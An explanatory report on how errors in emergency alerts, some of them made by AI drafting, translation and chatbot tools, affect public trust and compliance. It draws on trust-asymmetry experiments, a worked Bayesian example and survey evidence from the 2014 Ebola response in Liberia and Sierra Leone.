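# How AI errors in crisis communication can destroy public trust and compliance

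## What counts as crisis communication, and what does AI do in it?

Crisis communication is what an authority tells the public before, during and after an emergency so that people can protect themselves. A county emergency office, health ministry or weather service might issue an evacuation order or a boil-water notice, appeal to people to get vaccinated, or publish a web page that answers questions about an outbreak. The message works only if many people believe it and act on it, sometimes within minutes. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, asked officials from 14 American jurisdictions which functions were most critical to saving lives and property, and they named public information and warning most often (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026, *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*).

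Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now draft, translate and illustrate some crisis alerts and answer some of the public's questions, and they sometimes make mistakes. An error can hurt people directly by sending them to the wrong place. It may also reduce their trust in the authority during the next emergency, because people who followed a bad message have a reason to doubt the next one. Most of the evidence on this loss of trust comes from decades of research on human failures, and much less comes from AI failures.

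This report covers unintentional errors by an authority or by a company that passes on an authority's advice. Deliberate fakes, such as a forged evacuation map or a cloned recording of a governor's voice, are a separate problem that authorities fight with authentication and policing.

### The path of a warning

In a hypothetical case, a wildfire starts at dusk upwind of a small town. A camera picks up the smoke, and a duty officer at the county emergency office opens a computer model that projects where the fire will be by midnight. Based on that projection, the fire chief and the emergency manager decide to evacuate two zones on the west side. One staff member drafts the alert, another translates it into Spanish, and a supervisor approves both versions. A notification platform sends the alert to phones in the two zones, and local radio and the county website carry it too. A couple in one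 of the houses reads it, looks outside for smoke, rings a neighbour, searches the web for the name of the fire, and decides whether to leave.

An error can enter at every step. If the camera software mistakes fog for smoke, the county warns of a fire that does not exist. If the model places the fire too far north, officials evacuate the wrong zone, or the right one too late. The draft may name a road that the fire has already blocked, and the translation may turn "leave now" into "you may leave". A tired supervisor may approve text that reads well but is wrong, which is an example of overreliance (following a system's advice when it is wrong). The platform may send the alert to the other side of the county. Even if all of this goes well, the couple's web search may return a summary of yesterday's order, which did not include their street.

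RAND, an American research institute, examined 1,179 AI products related to emergency work. Its report, *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026), describes AI as concentrated in traffic analysis and in the early steps, such as detecting the hazard, modelling its course and composing the text. People or fixed rules still largely handle issuing orders and delivering alerts, so a person normally sees an AI error in an evacuation order before it reaches a phone. Chatbots and search summaries are the exception because they show AI-generated text directly to the reader.

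### Trust and compliance

Public trust means people's readiness to rely on an authority because they think it is competent and honest. People may believe only one of these, as when residents think the county means well but is incompetent, or that it is capable but self-serving. An error is a competence failure if people attribute it to inability, and an integrity failure if they attribute it to dishonesty or bad intent. The same error can be seen either way. Suppose an alert gives the wrong address for a shelter. If the county corrects it within twenty minutes, most residents will probably see it as a mistake. If officials insist for a day that the address was right, residents will start to suspect them of lying.

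It also matters whether people trust the message, the agency or the tool. The couple in the invented case may believe tonight's alert because they can smell the smoke, even if they think poorly of the county, or they may trust the county but doubt its chatbot. Spillover is a loss of trust that spreads from the thing that failed to other systems, programmes or institutions. Much of the worry about AI errors is about spillover, such as a chatbot's bad answer lowering people's trust in the health department behind it.

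Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* describes surveys of communication professionals and of the public in the United States and Britain. Higher trust in AI went with stronger trust in the organisation in Britain, and with greater willingness to pass messages on in the United States. Cheng interprets this as trust in AI leading to the other two. That may be right, but the surveys would show much the same pattern if some people were simply more trusting of both AI and organisations.

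Compliance means doing what the authority asks, such as leaving, isolating or taking the vaccine. Surveys of trust can be a poor guide to this behaviour. It is easy to tick "I would evacuate" on a survey, but when the time comes the same person may have no car or a relative who cannot be moved, and may stay despite trusting the county completely. People who tell a pollster that the government always lies may still leave when their neighbours do, or when a deputy knocks on the door. Surveys also typically measure trust in an authority in general, whereas people decide whether to act on one message about one danger. A fall in measured trust therefore does not by itself show that fewer people will act, and stated intention needs to be kept separate from what people did.

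### Kinds of error

Six kinds of error recur in emergencies. The examples are invented.

- A false alarm is a warning of a danger that does not arrive. Sirens tell a valley that its dam is failing, and the dam holds.
- A missed warning is a danger that arrives with no warning, or with one too late to use. The flood alert reaches phones when the water is already in the street.
- A wrong instruction concerns a real danger but tells people to do the wrong thing or go to the wrong place. During a chemical leak the alert says to drive out of town, when residents should stay indoors with the windows shut.
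- Outdated advice was correct once. A health department's chatbot still recommends five days of isolation a week after the department changed it to ten.
- In a contradiction between channels, two official messages disagree. The county's text alert says the bridge is open and its website says it is closed.
- An invented source is a reference to something that does not exist. A leaflet on water safety cites a laboratory report that nobody wrote.

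A false alarm is not necessarily a mistake. If a county orders evacuation whenever the chance of a flood reaches one in five, about four in five orders given right at that threshold will prove unnecessary, but the policy may still be a good one. An invented source is always a mistake, even if it does no physical harm.

Errors also differ in who finds out about them. After a false warning that a dam will fail, everyone in the valley learns that the dam held, but a chatbot's wrong answer may reach only one person, who may never learn it was wrong. A public error is one that becomes widely known, and only a public error can lower the trust of people who never received the message.

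### The jobs AI does

In forecasting, AI models project how a fire will spread or how deep a flood will be, and officials act on the projection. The public sees only the resulting order. RAND researcher Glen Woodbury says in the podcast *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026) that emergency managers often use this kind of AI without knowing it, because vendors have built it into the forecasting, mapping and translation tools the managers already had.

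Drafting is a newer use of AI. Several products now compose or shorten the text of an alert, and the human writing they would replace is often poor. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, includes a simulated alert about an ammonia leak in which the county orders everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols immediately". Few residents would guess that SIP means sheltering in place. An AI draft that put this into plain English would be an improvement, and a fair account of AI errors has to compare them with the flaws in alerts like this one.

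AI translation offers a similar gain, but an official who cannot read the language cannot check the result. The health department of Johnson County, Kansas, gives its staff handheld AI translators that cover more than 90 languages. Nicolaus (2025) reports in *Public health communicators finding promise in AI tools* that staff find the devices accurate for most conversations, but that the devices have trouble with Low German and some Burmese dialects. They also have trouble with "varicella" but not with "chickenpox".

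Communicators use image generators to make maps, posters and pictures of people who resemble the community they serve. A polished graphic can be wrong in ways that only a specialist will spot, as when a local emergency manager published a chatbot's inaccurate picture of a hurricane's winds, an incident that Bittle (2026) describes in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*

Official chatbots answer the public's questions in the authority's name. The Red Cross has one called Clara, which helps people find disaster assistance. The research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago has built chatbots that health departments can train on subjects such as vaccines. Staff can test these chatbots beforehand, but they cannot approve each answer before a resident reads it.

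The remaining job is summarising official advice, which search engines and general-purpose chatbots do on platforms the authority does not control, for people who may never open the original. According to Nicolaus, NORC estimates that 17% of American adults use AI for health information at least once a month. A resident who gets a garbled version of the county's order this way may not know who made the mistake, and the county may be unaware of it.

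### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

Most drafting tools and chatbots run on large language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and a model writes an answer by repeating that prediction. When the training text covers a subject well, the likely sentence is usually true. When coverage is thin, the model can produce a plausible but false sentence, such as one that gives a wrong phone number with the correct area code or lists a shelter at a school that has closed. Engineers call these errors hallucinations. They are worded as fluently as correct answers, so readers can't tell them apart by the wording. Many systems now search the web first and answer from the pages they find, which improves accuracy but makes the answer depend on those pages. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overview, the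 summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

How often this happens depends heavily on the subject. Shao cites a test in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of the academic references it supplied on scientific topics with a broad consensus. A new emergency is much harder because the facts that matter are hours old and appear in no training text, so the model has only what it can look up or what an official gives it.

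### How many agencies use it

The available surveys count agencies that have AI or use it for at least one purpose, which is a looser measure than counting the emergency messages AI helps write.

The best national figures on AI in American emergency offices are already old. They come from Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study*, which surveyed local and state offices between August 2024 and March 2025. According to RAND's summary of the results, 23% of local offices and 58% of state offices had access to some form of AI, though they did not necessarily use it. Nearly 24% of local agencies responded, according to IAEM, the emergency managers' professional association and a partner in the study. Use has almost certainly grown since, though the evidence is anecdotal. Bittle reports that most emergency agencies do not permit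 staff to use generative AI, but that most experts believe its use is already pervasive in state and local offices.

Health agencies appear to be further along. The Association of State and Territorial Health Officials surveyed American state and territorial health agencies about AI and received about forty replies. In its report *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), 30% of respondents reported using AI to create content and reports, 20% for chatbots and 16% for communications campaigns and community engagement, while about a third used no AI. When asked about obstacles, 45% named the accuracy of AI-based data and only 14% named a lack of public trust in the technology. The World Health Organization's European office reports that half the countries in its region have introduced AI chatbots for patients, but that figure covers health care in general and is weak evidence about their use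 in emergencies.

Local figures are higher. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) found known AI use in 83% of the districts that answered a February 2026 survey. Only 54 of Ohio's 111 districts replied, and those already interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The question was also broader than ASTHO's, since any known use counted. Most of the districts that had brought AI into their work relied on free tools. Only 28% had a written AI policy, and a third had no clear person in charge of AI decisions.

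Some of this use happens without the agencies' knowledge. Greenberg and Anderson report that several emergency managers in the Aspen Digital workshops said they or their staff used language models through personal accounts. Officials whose organisations had not approved a model worried that less experienced colleagues would miss a model's errors and act on them.

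## Does one error cost more trust than one success earns?

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people judge risk, argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that one bad event lowers trust more than one comparable good event raises it. He called this trust asymmetry, and wrote that trust usually grows slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". If he is right, one alert that directs people to a closed shelter could noticeably lower residents' trust in a county, even after a year of accurate alerts.

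### Forty-five news items about a nuclear plant

Slovic and three colleagues based the claim on a survey of 103 people. They asked each person to imagine a nuclear power plant and gave them 45 possible news items about it, such as that the plant kept good records or that it kept poor ones. Participants marked whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much. They rated each item as though it were the only news they had heard, according to the archived description of the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998).

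The 1993 paper gave only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report averages for all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points, about one and a half times the 3.07 points by which good news raised it. The effects varied widely between items. Giving a local board the power to close the plant raised trust most, and donations to local charities raised it least. Falsified records and drunken employees lowered trust most, while a serious accident that staff brought under control was among the bad items that lowered it least.

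Slovic thought bad events were easier to notice than good ones. An accident, a lie or a discovered error is a definite incident, but good performance has no obvious unit, and he asked how many positive events one day of safe operation represents. Much official information has the same problem, since nobody reports that a health department's web page gave the right isolation period. He also thought that people give bad news more weight once they notice it, and that they believe it more readily. Eiser and White describe a later study by Siegrist and Cvetkovich that supports this last point. People who read invented information about a food colouring trusted the message that it was harmful more than the message that it was safe.

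Other researchers have since found the asymmetry in different settings. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses and found that open communication about risks at work raised trust in management less than a lack of it lowered trust. Liang (2026), in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, ran an experiment with 1,973 people in China. Some read about a restaurant manager who kept using old frying oil, others read about a street seller who changed his oil every day, and a control group read nothing. The bad story lowered trust in other people by 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), and the good story raised it by 0.23.

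*For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes 21 studies by Annabelle Roberts and two colleagues, with nearly 12,000 participants. Ten used online games played for money, and the rest asked about situations such as lending something to a neighbour. One betrayal lowered people's trust in the next stranger about twice as much as one good experience raised it, but this did not happen when the partner was an algorithm.

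These studies measured different things, and Liang and Roberts asked about trust in people rather than in agencies. Even so, wherever the researchers give figures, the loss is about one and a half to two times the gain, a fairly modest imbalance. If gains and losses simply added up, two successes would roughly offset one failure. None of the experiments can show whether they do, because participants reacted to a single piece of news, and in Slovic's survey they were also predicting their own reactions.

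### What people already believe

Slovic asked about nuclear power, an industry that many people already disliked. His participants may have given the bad news more weight because it matched their existing views. If so, a well-liked institution would lose less trust from one error.

Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, tested this with two surveys, one about nuclear power and one about the food supply. People who initially distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after either good or bad news. In the nuclear survey, they also judged the bad news more informative than the good. Existing opinions therefore persisted despite new information, which helps a trusted authority after an error but makes it harder for a distrusted one to gain trust after a success.

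Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad events had more effect than good ones overall, but people with clear views for or against the technology mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Among people in the middle, bad news had more effect than good news. Many residents will be in the middle when a new virus appears or a county launches a chatbot, so an early error could do more harm than the same error after several years of service.

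Eiser and White describe another experiment, in which participants read six good and six bad news items of the same kinds about either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which they viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power. For pharmaceuticals, good news had the larger effect, which is the opposite of what Slovic's principle predicts.

Real events have also had smaller or shorter effects than the asymmetry principle suggests. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, then surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier views still strongly predicted their later ones. However, the respondents could blame a foreign operator, which residents cannot do when their own county makes the mistake. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*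 uses Eurobarometer surveys to follow British opinion through a run of bad news about biotechnology in the 1990s. Trust in those who managed the risks fell between 1996 and 1999, then rose sharply by 2002, although the principle predicts a slow recovery. National averages cannot isolate the effect of any one event, but these are evidence against the idea that lost trust always takes longer to return than it took to lose.

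### Single incidents, standing policies and concealment

Some of Slovic's items described a single incident, such as an accident at a plant in another state, while others described how the plant always worked, such as careful selection and training of staff. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, separated the two types in Slovic's data and then ran a new survey with clearer items. The table gives the average change in trust in nuclear managers, with figures from Eiser and White's later account.

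| Data | Good event | Bad event | Good policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's survey (−7 to +7) | +2.50 | −5.10 | +3.64 | −4.35 |
| White and Eiser's survey (−3 to +3) | +0.83 | −1.55 | +1.69 | −1.68 |

In both Slovic's survey and the new one, a bad event lowered trust about twice as much as a good event raised it. For policies, the gap was much smaller in Slovic's survey and disappeared in the new one, though only about three dozen people rated the new survey's nuclear items. A policy covers many occasions, so people learn more from a good policy than from one good deed. Even for the pharmaceutical industry, where good policies had more effect than bad ones, single bad events had more effect than single good ones.

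The asymmetry between losing and earning trust is strongest for single events, such as a wrong translation of an evacuation order. Announcing a policy that a fluent speaker checks every translation may earn more trust than pointing to any number of translations that happened to be right.

In White and Eiser's *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (2006), participants rated managers who correctly reported a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly judged that there was no danger. For each outcome, the managers were either open with the public or not. In the nuclear version of the experiment, openness raised trust by 0.22 points on average and a lack of it lowered trust by 0.80. Trust fell by an average of 0.19 points after correct decisions and 0.39 after wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

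In Eiser and White's study, an openly announced false alarm raised trust more than an openly announced real danger did. Trust fell steeply only when managers missed a danger and then hid it. It fell far less when they publicly admitted that they had ignored signs of corrosion before a toxic leak. Eiser and White caution that these findings concern single decisions about technological hazards, and that people may well tolerate one false alarm but not several.

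They also found that when one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller extent, in doctors in general. This small-scale spillover suggests that a bad answer from one department's chatbot could also reduce trust in a neighbouring department.

### Incompetence and dishonesty

The most damaging items in Slovic's survey included falsified records, a cover-up and a lie to the government. These are integrity failures, and there is a good argument that people draw much stronger conclusions from them than from competence failures.

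Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed students a filmed interview with an accountant applying for a job. The recruiter mentioned a report that she had filed a tax return understating a client's income in her last job. The return was the same in both versions of the film, but some students heard that she did not know the tax rules, and others heard that she understated the income on purpose.

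In a pilot, 71 students rated her on seven-point scales before and after the accusation, and both versions lowered her ratings sharply. The accusation of ignorance cut her competence rating from 5.64 to 2.68. It also cut her integrity rating from 5.32 to 3.51, possibly because the film stopped before she could reply. The accusation of intent cut her integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. Students' willingness to hire her fell by 2.02 points after the accusation of ignorance and 2.84 after the accusation of intent. A more general measure of their willingness to rely on her fell by 1.48 points in both cases. The initial loss of trust from a competence failure can therefore be nearly as large as that from an integrity failure.

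The difference showed up in what happened next. In the main experiment, with 200 other students, the applicant replied to the accusation. Students who saw her admit ignorance and apologise rated her competence at 4.56, well above the pilot's low point. Those who saw her admit intent and apologise rated her integrity at only 2.73. When an official inquiry confirmed the accusation in a second experiment, with 444 students, the two ratings were 4.30 and 2.63. Admitting the fault left people fairly willing to believe that she was competent, and much less willing to believe that she was honest. (How the form of an apology affects recovery is a separate matter.)

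Kim and colleagues explain this with a 1979 theory by the psychologists Reeder and Brewer. People assume that a skilled person can perform well or badly depending on the circumstances, while an unskilled person can only perform badly. They therefore treat one success as strong evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it. With honesty, they assume that a dishonest person may behave honestly while someone is watching but an honest person does not cheat, so they take a single act of cheating as proof of dishonesty. On this theory, one failure affects trust more than one success does when people are judging integrity, and less when they are judging competence.

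When a task is difficult, one success can be stronger evidence about competence than one failure. Someone who hits a home run must be able to bat, and striking out later does not disprove it. Much of crisis communication is routine, however, and even a careless office usually gets a shelter's address right. A wrong address is therefore stronger evidence about the office's competence than a correct one. Forecasting where a hurricane will come ashore is harder, and good forecasters often miss. Residents therefore have reason to forgive a poor forecast more readily than a wrong address, although both are competence failures.

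In the experiments, students judged a stranger, and nobody's safety was at stake. But a public authority has a long record, and residents often have to guess which kind of failure they are seeing.

### A worked example

Much of trust asymmetry can follow from sound reasoning about evidence, although psychologists often describe it as a bias. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, can produce this asymmetry.

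Suppose residents know that their emergency office is one of two types. A careful office gets 1 message in 1,000 wrong, and a careless one gets 1 in 20 wrong. Residents are 90% sure that theirs is careful, so the odds are 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 to 1. After each message they apply the rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result from a careful office ÷ chance of it from a careless office)

Then the office makes an error. A careful office errs with probability 0.001 and a careless one with probability 0.05, so the error multiplies the odds that the office is careful by 0.001 ÷ 0.05, or 1/50. The odds fall from 9 to 9 × 1/50 = 0.18. Dividing the odds by one plus themselves gives the probability, 0.18 ÷ 1.18 = 0.153. Belief that the office is careful has dropped from 90% to about 15%.

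A correct message has far less effect. The ratio is 0.999 ÷ 0.95 = 1.0516, so if the office had got that message right, the odds would have risen from 9 to 9.46 and belief from 90% to 90.4%. The error lowers belief by 75 percentage points and the success raises it by less than half a point, although the residents have no bias. They expect an error in only about 1 message in 170, so each one carries a lot of information.

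Correct messages have to multiply the odds by 50 to get back to 90%. The number of messages needed, n, satisfies 1.0516ⁿ = 50, so n = ln 50 ÷ ln 1.0516 = 3.912 ÷ 0.0503 = 77.8, or 78 messages. An office that sends two alerts a month would need more than three years.

If the careless office is instead nearly as good as the careful one and errs only 1 time in 500, the ratio for an error becomes 0.001 ÷ 0.002 = 1/2. The odds fall from 9 to 4.5, and belief falls to 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82%. Recovery only requires doubling the odds, but each correct message multiplies them by 0.999 ÷ 0.998 = 1.001002, so it takes ln 2 ÷ ln 1.001002 = 0.6931 ÷ 0.0010015, or about 690 correct messages. When the two types behave almost alike, residents learn little from an error about which one they have and even less from a success, so a small loss of trust can last longer than a large one.

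A strong reputation gives some protection. If residents in the first case had started out 99% sure, the odds would have fallen from 99:1 to 1.98:1, leaving them about 66% sure.

The model treats every error as equal, whether the message misspelled a street or sent people towards a fire. It also assumes that everyone notices the successes. If residents notice only one correct message in ten, the office needs to send about 780 messages instead of 78. The two types never change in the model, whereas a real office can find a fault and fix it, after which its old error rate is a poor guide. Finally, the model counts each error as separate evidence, although a single fault in a translation tool could spoil forty alerts in one evening, which would reveal much less about the office than forty different mistakes.

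The model also assumes that residents agree about what an error means, but people in the surveys by Cvetkovich and colleagues and by Poortinga and Pidgeon did not. Someone who dislikes the county may see a mistranslation as proof of contempt for immigrants, while a supporter blames it on tired staff. In effect, they apply different ratios to the same event, so more evidence may not lead them to agree.

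### When one error should matter

An error should reduce trust mainly to the extent that a bad authority is more likely to make it than a good one. An invented laboratory report in a health leaflet is a bad sign, because an office that checks its references would almost never publish one. It suggests that nobody read the leaflet properly, which casts doubt on everything else the office has drafted the same way. A storm forecast that misses by fifty kilometres should matter little if the best forecasters miss by that much several times a year. An AI error can resemble either case, depending on whether ordinary checking would have caught it.

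One error should also damage trust more when the authority is new to people or already in doubt. It should do the most damage when officials hide it, since honest officials seldom hide their errors. An authority with a long and visible record can expect to keep most of the public's trust after an honest mistake on a hard problem.

Trust can fall a lot without compliance falling much. In the first version of the example, residents' confidence that their office is careful drops from 90% to 15%. But the chance that its next message is wrong rises only from about 0.6% to 4.3%, because even the careless office is right 19 times out of 20. If that message is an order to leave ahead of a wildfire, it still makes sense to leave, because a needless night in a motel is far better than staying in a burning house. Residents have less reason to keep using a chatbot after a wrong answer, because they can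 usually call the health department instead.

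## What did Ebola in West Africa show about distrust and compliance?

The studies described so far mostly asked people to react to invented news. In the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had to decide whether to follow orders from governments that many of them thought corrupt, and a wrong decision could kill their families. Human officials made the mistakes, so the epidemic bears on AI errors only by analogy. But it is one of the few emergencies with figures on both trust and compliance, because researchers interviewed people during the epidemic.

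### What the authorities asked of people

Ebola spreads through the body fluids of the sick and the dead, so it mainly infects people who nurse patients or prepare bodies for burial. *Development of a set of community-informed Ebola messages for Sierra Leone* (Kinsman, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2017) reports 28,646 cases and 11,323 deaths in the West African outbreak. Sierra Leone had 14,124 reported cases, Liberia 10,675 and Guinea 3,811. The first person fell ill in December 2013, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare an international emergency until August 2014, when the virus had already reached several large cities.

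Liberia's government closed the schools, banned public gatherings from July 2014 to January 2015, imposed a curfew from six in the evening and told people to stop shaking hands. It made harder demands of families, telling them to report sick relatives, name everyone who had touched them and leave the nursing to strangers in protective suits. It also told them not to wash the bodies of their dead, although custom required it.

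Obeying the Ebola measures was hard. In Monrovia, Liberia's capital, 47% of people interviewed late in the epidemic had lost their job in the previous six months, and 32% said that they or their family had gone without medical treatment because of the epidemic. A parent whose child had a fever, which in West Africa is often malaria, had to decide whether to hand the child over to a treatment centre full of Ebola patients.

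### The Monrovia survey

The Monrovia figures come from Blair, Morse and Tsai (2017), *Public health and public trust*. Between 6 December 2014 and 7 January 2015, interviewers visited 78 randomly chosen neighbourhoods and questioned one adult in each of 20 households per neighbourhood. The response rate was 95%, which is very high for any survey, especially one during an epidemic.

The researchers combined answers to six questions into a trust score from 0 to 6. The questions covered whether the government was able and willing to provide health care, and whether it and its health ministry were trustworthy or corrupt. A compliance score from 0 to 5 counted the precautions each person reported taking, and another score counted how many of five official policies the person supported.

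Most people in Monrovia said they followed the government's Ebola orders, though few trusted it. Only 24% trusted the government and 27% the health ministry, and 73% called the government corrupt. Yet 89% said they had always obeyed the curfew in the previous two weeks, 82% said they avoided physical contact, and 77% said they had always obeyed the ban on gatherings.

People who trusted it more complied more. The table compares people at the two ends of the trust scale, after adjusting for neighbourhood, education, income, age and other characteristics.

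| Reported precaution | Least trust | Most trust |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the ban on gatherings | 74% | 91% |
| Kept chlorinated water at home | 74% | 85% |
| Avoided physical contact | 80% | 89% |
| Obeyed the curfew | 87% | 95% |
| Used hand sanitiser daily | 43% | 50% |

The last difference could be due to chance. The five gaps add up to about half an extra precaution per person. In the regressions, a rise of one standard deviation in trust went with a rise of 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations in compliance and 0.18 to 0.22 in support for the policies. On its own, trust accounted for about 3% of the variation in compliance and 4% of the variation in support. These associations are statistically clear, and Blair and colleagues call them strong, but a person's trust in the government would have been a poor guide to whether that person complied.

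Even a modest difference in compliance can matter a great deal in an epidemic, because a few people can start a new chain of infections. Among the least trusting people, 26% broke the ban on gatherings, compared with 9% of the most trusting. *Cluster of Ebola Virus Disease, Bong and Montserrado Counties, Liberia* traces one such chain through interviews and treatment records. After a health worker with symptoms of Ebola died, people who distrusted government services tried to keep the body from being cremated, and officials were slow to find those who had been exposed. The virus went on spreading in two counties. The investigation provides evidence of what people did, which a survey of self-reported behaviour cannot.

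Trust mattered more for opinions than for behaviour. Support for the curfew was 30 percentage points higher among the most trusting people than among the least, but reported obedience was only 8 points higher. People may have obeyed because they feared the disease or the police, or because their neighbours were obeying. Anyone who used a poll of support for the curfew to predict compliance would have greatly overestimated the effect of distrust.

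### Distrust without ignorance

Many responders thought people disobeyed because they did not understand the disease. AFP's *Ebola* (2014) reported aid workers' complaint that Liberians were dying of ignorance, and a senator's call for a campaign "even from door to door".

Blair and colleagues tested this explanation. They asked people about three common misconceptions, such as the belief that salt water cures Ebola, and had them name as many symptoms and routes of infection as they could. Distrustful people held no more false beliefs than trusting people, and they named slightly more routes of infection, an average of 2.91 compared with 2.63. Many who refused to comply may therefore have known how Ebola spread but doubted the people giving the orders.

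Other research in Liberia complicates this. *Are socio-demographic and economic characteristics good predictors of misinformation during an epidemic?* identifies trust in government as the most important predictor of who was misinformed. The results may depend on which beliefs researchers ask about, since someone can know how Ebola spreads and still believe that officials are spreading it on purpose.

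Suspicion of that kind was common. In *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings*, Tsai, Morse and Blair (2020) report from the same survey that 38% of people remembered believing, in July 2014, that Ebola was "a lie just so the government could get money". The survey took place about five months later, when the disease was undeniable and admitting to the belief may have been embarrassing, so the true share could have been higher.

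The survey also found that 73% of people trusted international charities and aid organisations. This trust had no clear association with compliance, and Blair and colleagues conclude that such groups cannot stand in for a government. That conclusion may be too strong. They measured this trust with only two questions, and most people answered favourably, which left less variation to study. The curfew and the ban were also government orders, so a person's opinion of a foreign charity had little bearing on them. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a distrusted authority can gain compliance by working with a trusted partner.

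None of this proves that distrust caused disobedience. People who trusted the government may have been readier to tell an interviewer that they had obeyed it, which would exaggerate the association. The interviews also took place about four months after the epidemic's peak, and only in Monrovia, where quarantines and similar restrictions were shorter and lighter than in Guinea and Sierra Leone. Blair and colleagues think that these two limits, if anything, made the association look weaker than it was. Hardship during the epidemic may also have reduced trust, since people who had suffered more of it trusted the government less, especially if they had seen dead bodies lying uncollected in the street.

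### "There is no cure"

Some official messages made things worse. When the outbreak reached Sierra Leone, many people denied that Ebola existed or said that the government had invented it to make money. According to Kinsman and colleagues, the early messages tried to convince them by stressing that the disease was real and deadly, and had no vaccine, treatment or cure.

People who believed this reasonably concluded that if doctors could do nothing, there was no point in sending a sick child or husband to die among strangers. Families nursed the sick at home without protective clothing, and many caught the virus. When a patient died at home, mourners could catch it at the funeral too. WHO estimated in November 2014 that 80% of Sierra Leone's cases were linked to traditional burials and funeral practices.

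The same message went out in the neighbouring countries. According to ACAPS (2015), a group that analyses humanitarian crises, Liberians reacted with mistrust and fear when Ebola was first portrayed as an incurable killer. Jérôme Mouton, who led the Médecins Sans Frontières team in Guinea, told the journalist Amzath Fassassi that the first broadcasts there presented Ebola as a disease that "kills almost every time".

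The officials' statement was true, since no approved vaccine or drug existed in 2014. But they left out that fluids and nursing improved a patient's chances, and that moving the patient protected the rest of the household. None of the six kinds of error listed earlier quite covers this, because the harm came from how a sensible listener would act on accurate information. A fact-checker would have approved the message, even if an AI tool had drafted it.

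This case also fits poorly with the idea that errors do their damage by destroying trust. The message did harm because people believed it. People who dismissed everything the government said had one less reason to keep their relatives at home.

ACAPS's *Ebola Outbreak, Sierra Leone* (2015) reports that people understood the early messages to mean "If you catch Ebola, you will die", and that officials eventually changed the message to "If you catch Ebola, you can survive". Students in a focus group in Freetown, the capital, said that conflicting and changing messages had created distrust between patients and medical staff. Another campaign told people to wash their hands in chlorinated water, and some concluded that chlorine was a cure and drank it.

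No one knows how many infections the "no cure" messages caused. Kinsman and colleagues held 16 group discussions and 24 interviews, which can show people's reasons but not how common they were. ACAPS did not measure the effect of any message and had trouble finding the early ones. People also had good reasons, apart from the messages, to stay away from treatment centres. *Fears and Misperceptions of the Ebola Response System during the 2014-2015 Outbreak* reports that Sierra Leoneans with a fever were reluctant to call the national hotline because they had seen so many patients die early in the epidemic and feared they would not come back alive. In national surveys, most people said they intended to use the response system, but few of them did.

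The services people were told to use were also often missing, a problem that better wording could not fix. Bedrosian, Young and colleagues report in *Lessons of Risk Communication and Health Promotion* that Liberia's government told people with symptoms to go straight to hospitals and clinics that lacked the beds and staff to treat them. In Sierra Leone, officials told families to isolate the sick and call an ambulance, but the country had only a fraction of the ambulances it needed.

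### The West Point quarantine

West Point is a crowded settlement of tens of thousands of people on a peninsula in Monrovia. In August 2014 the authorities opened a holding centre for suspected Ebola patients in a school there and brought in patients from other parts of the city. Many residents objected, and some did not believe in the disease. On 16 August a crowd broke into the centre. The patients left, and looters carried off possibly infectious bedding. *An Outbreak of Fearsome Photos and Headlines* (Halsey, 2016) mentions the destruction of a Liberian treatment centre that month as one of several attacks on the response in the region.

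The government responded by sending police and soldiers to seal off the whole settlement. Residents woke on 20 August to find the cordon in place, with no time to have bought food or made arrangements for work. When officials came to escort the local commissioner and her family out, a crowd gathered, people threw stones and the security forces opened fire. Shakie Kamara, a 15-year-old boy, died of his wounds. Food prices rose sharply inside the cordon, and some residents got out by bribing the guards. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days.

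The measure was flawed as public health because it shut infected and uninfected people in together and gave anyone with symptoms a reason to hide them. Residents also saw an official's family leave while their own families were kept in by soldiers. They could reasonably conclude that the government was not just incompetent, but cared more about protecting the rest of the city than about protecting them. If the laboratory findings on integrity apply, people find this kind of failure the hardest to forgive. In a news report of the shooting quoted by Tsai and colleagues, President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf blamed the spread of Ebola partly on "disrespect for the warnings by the government".

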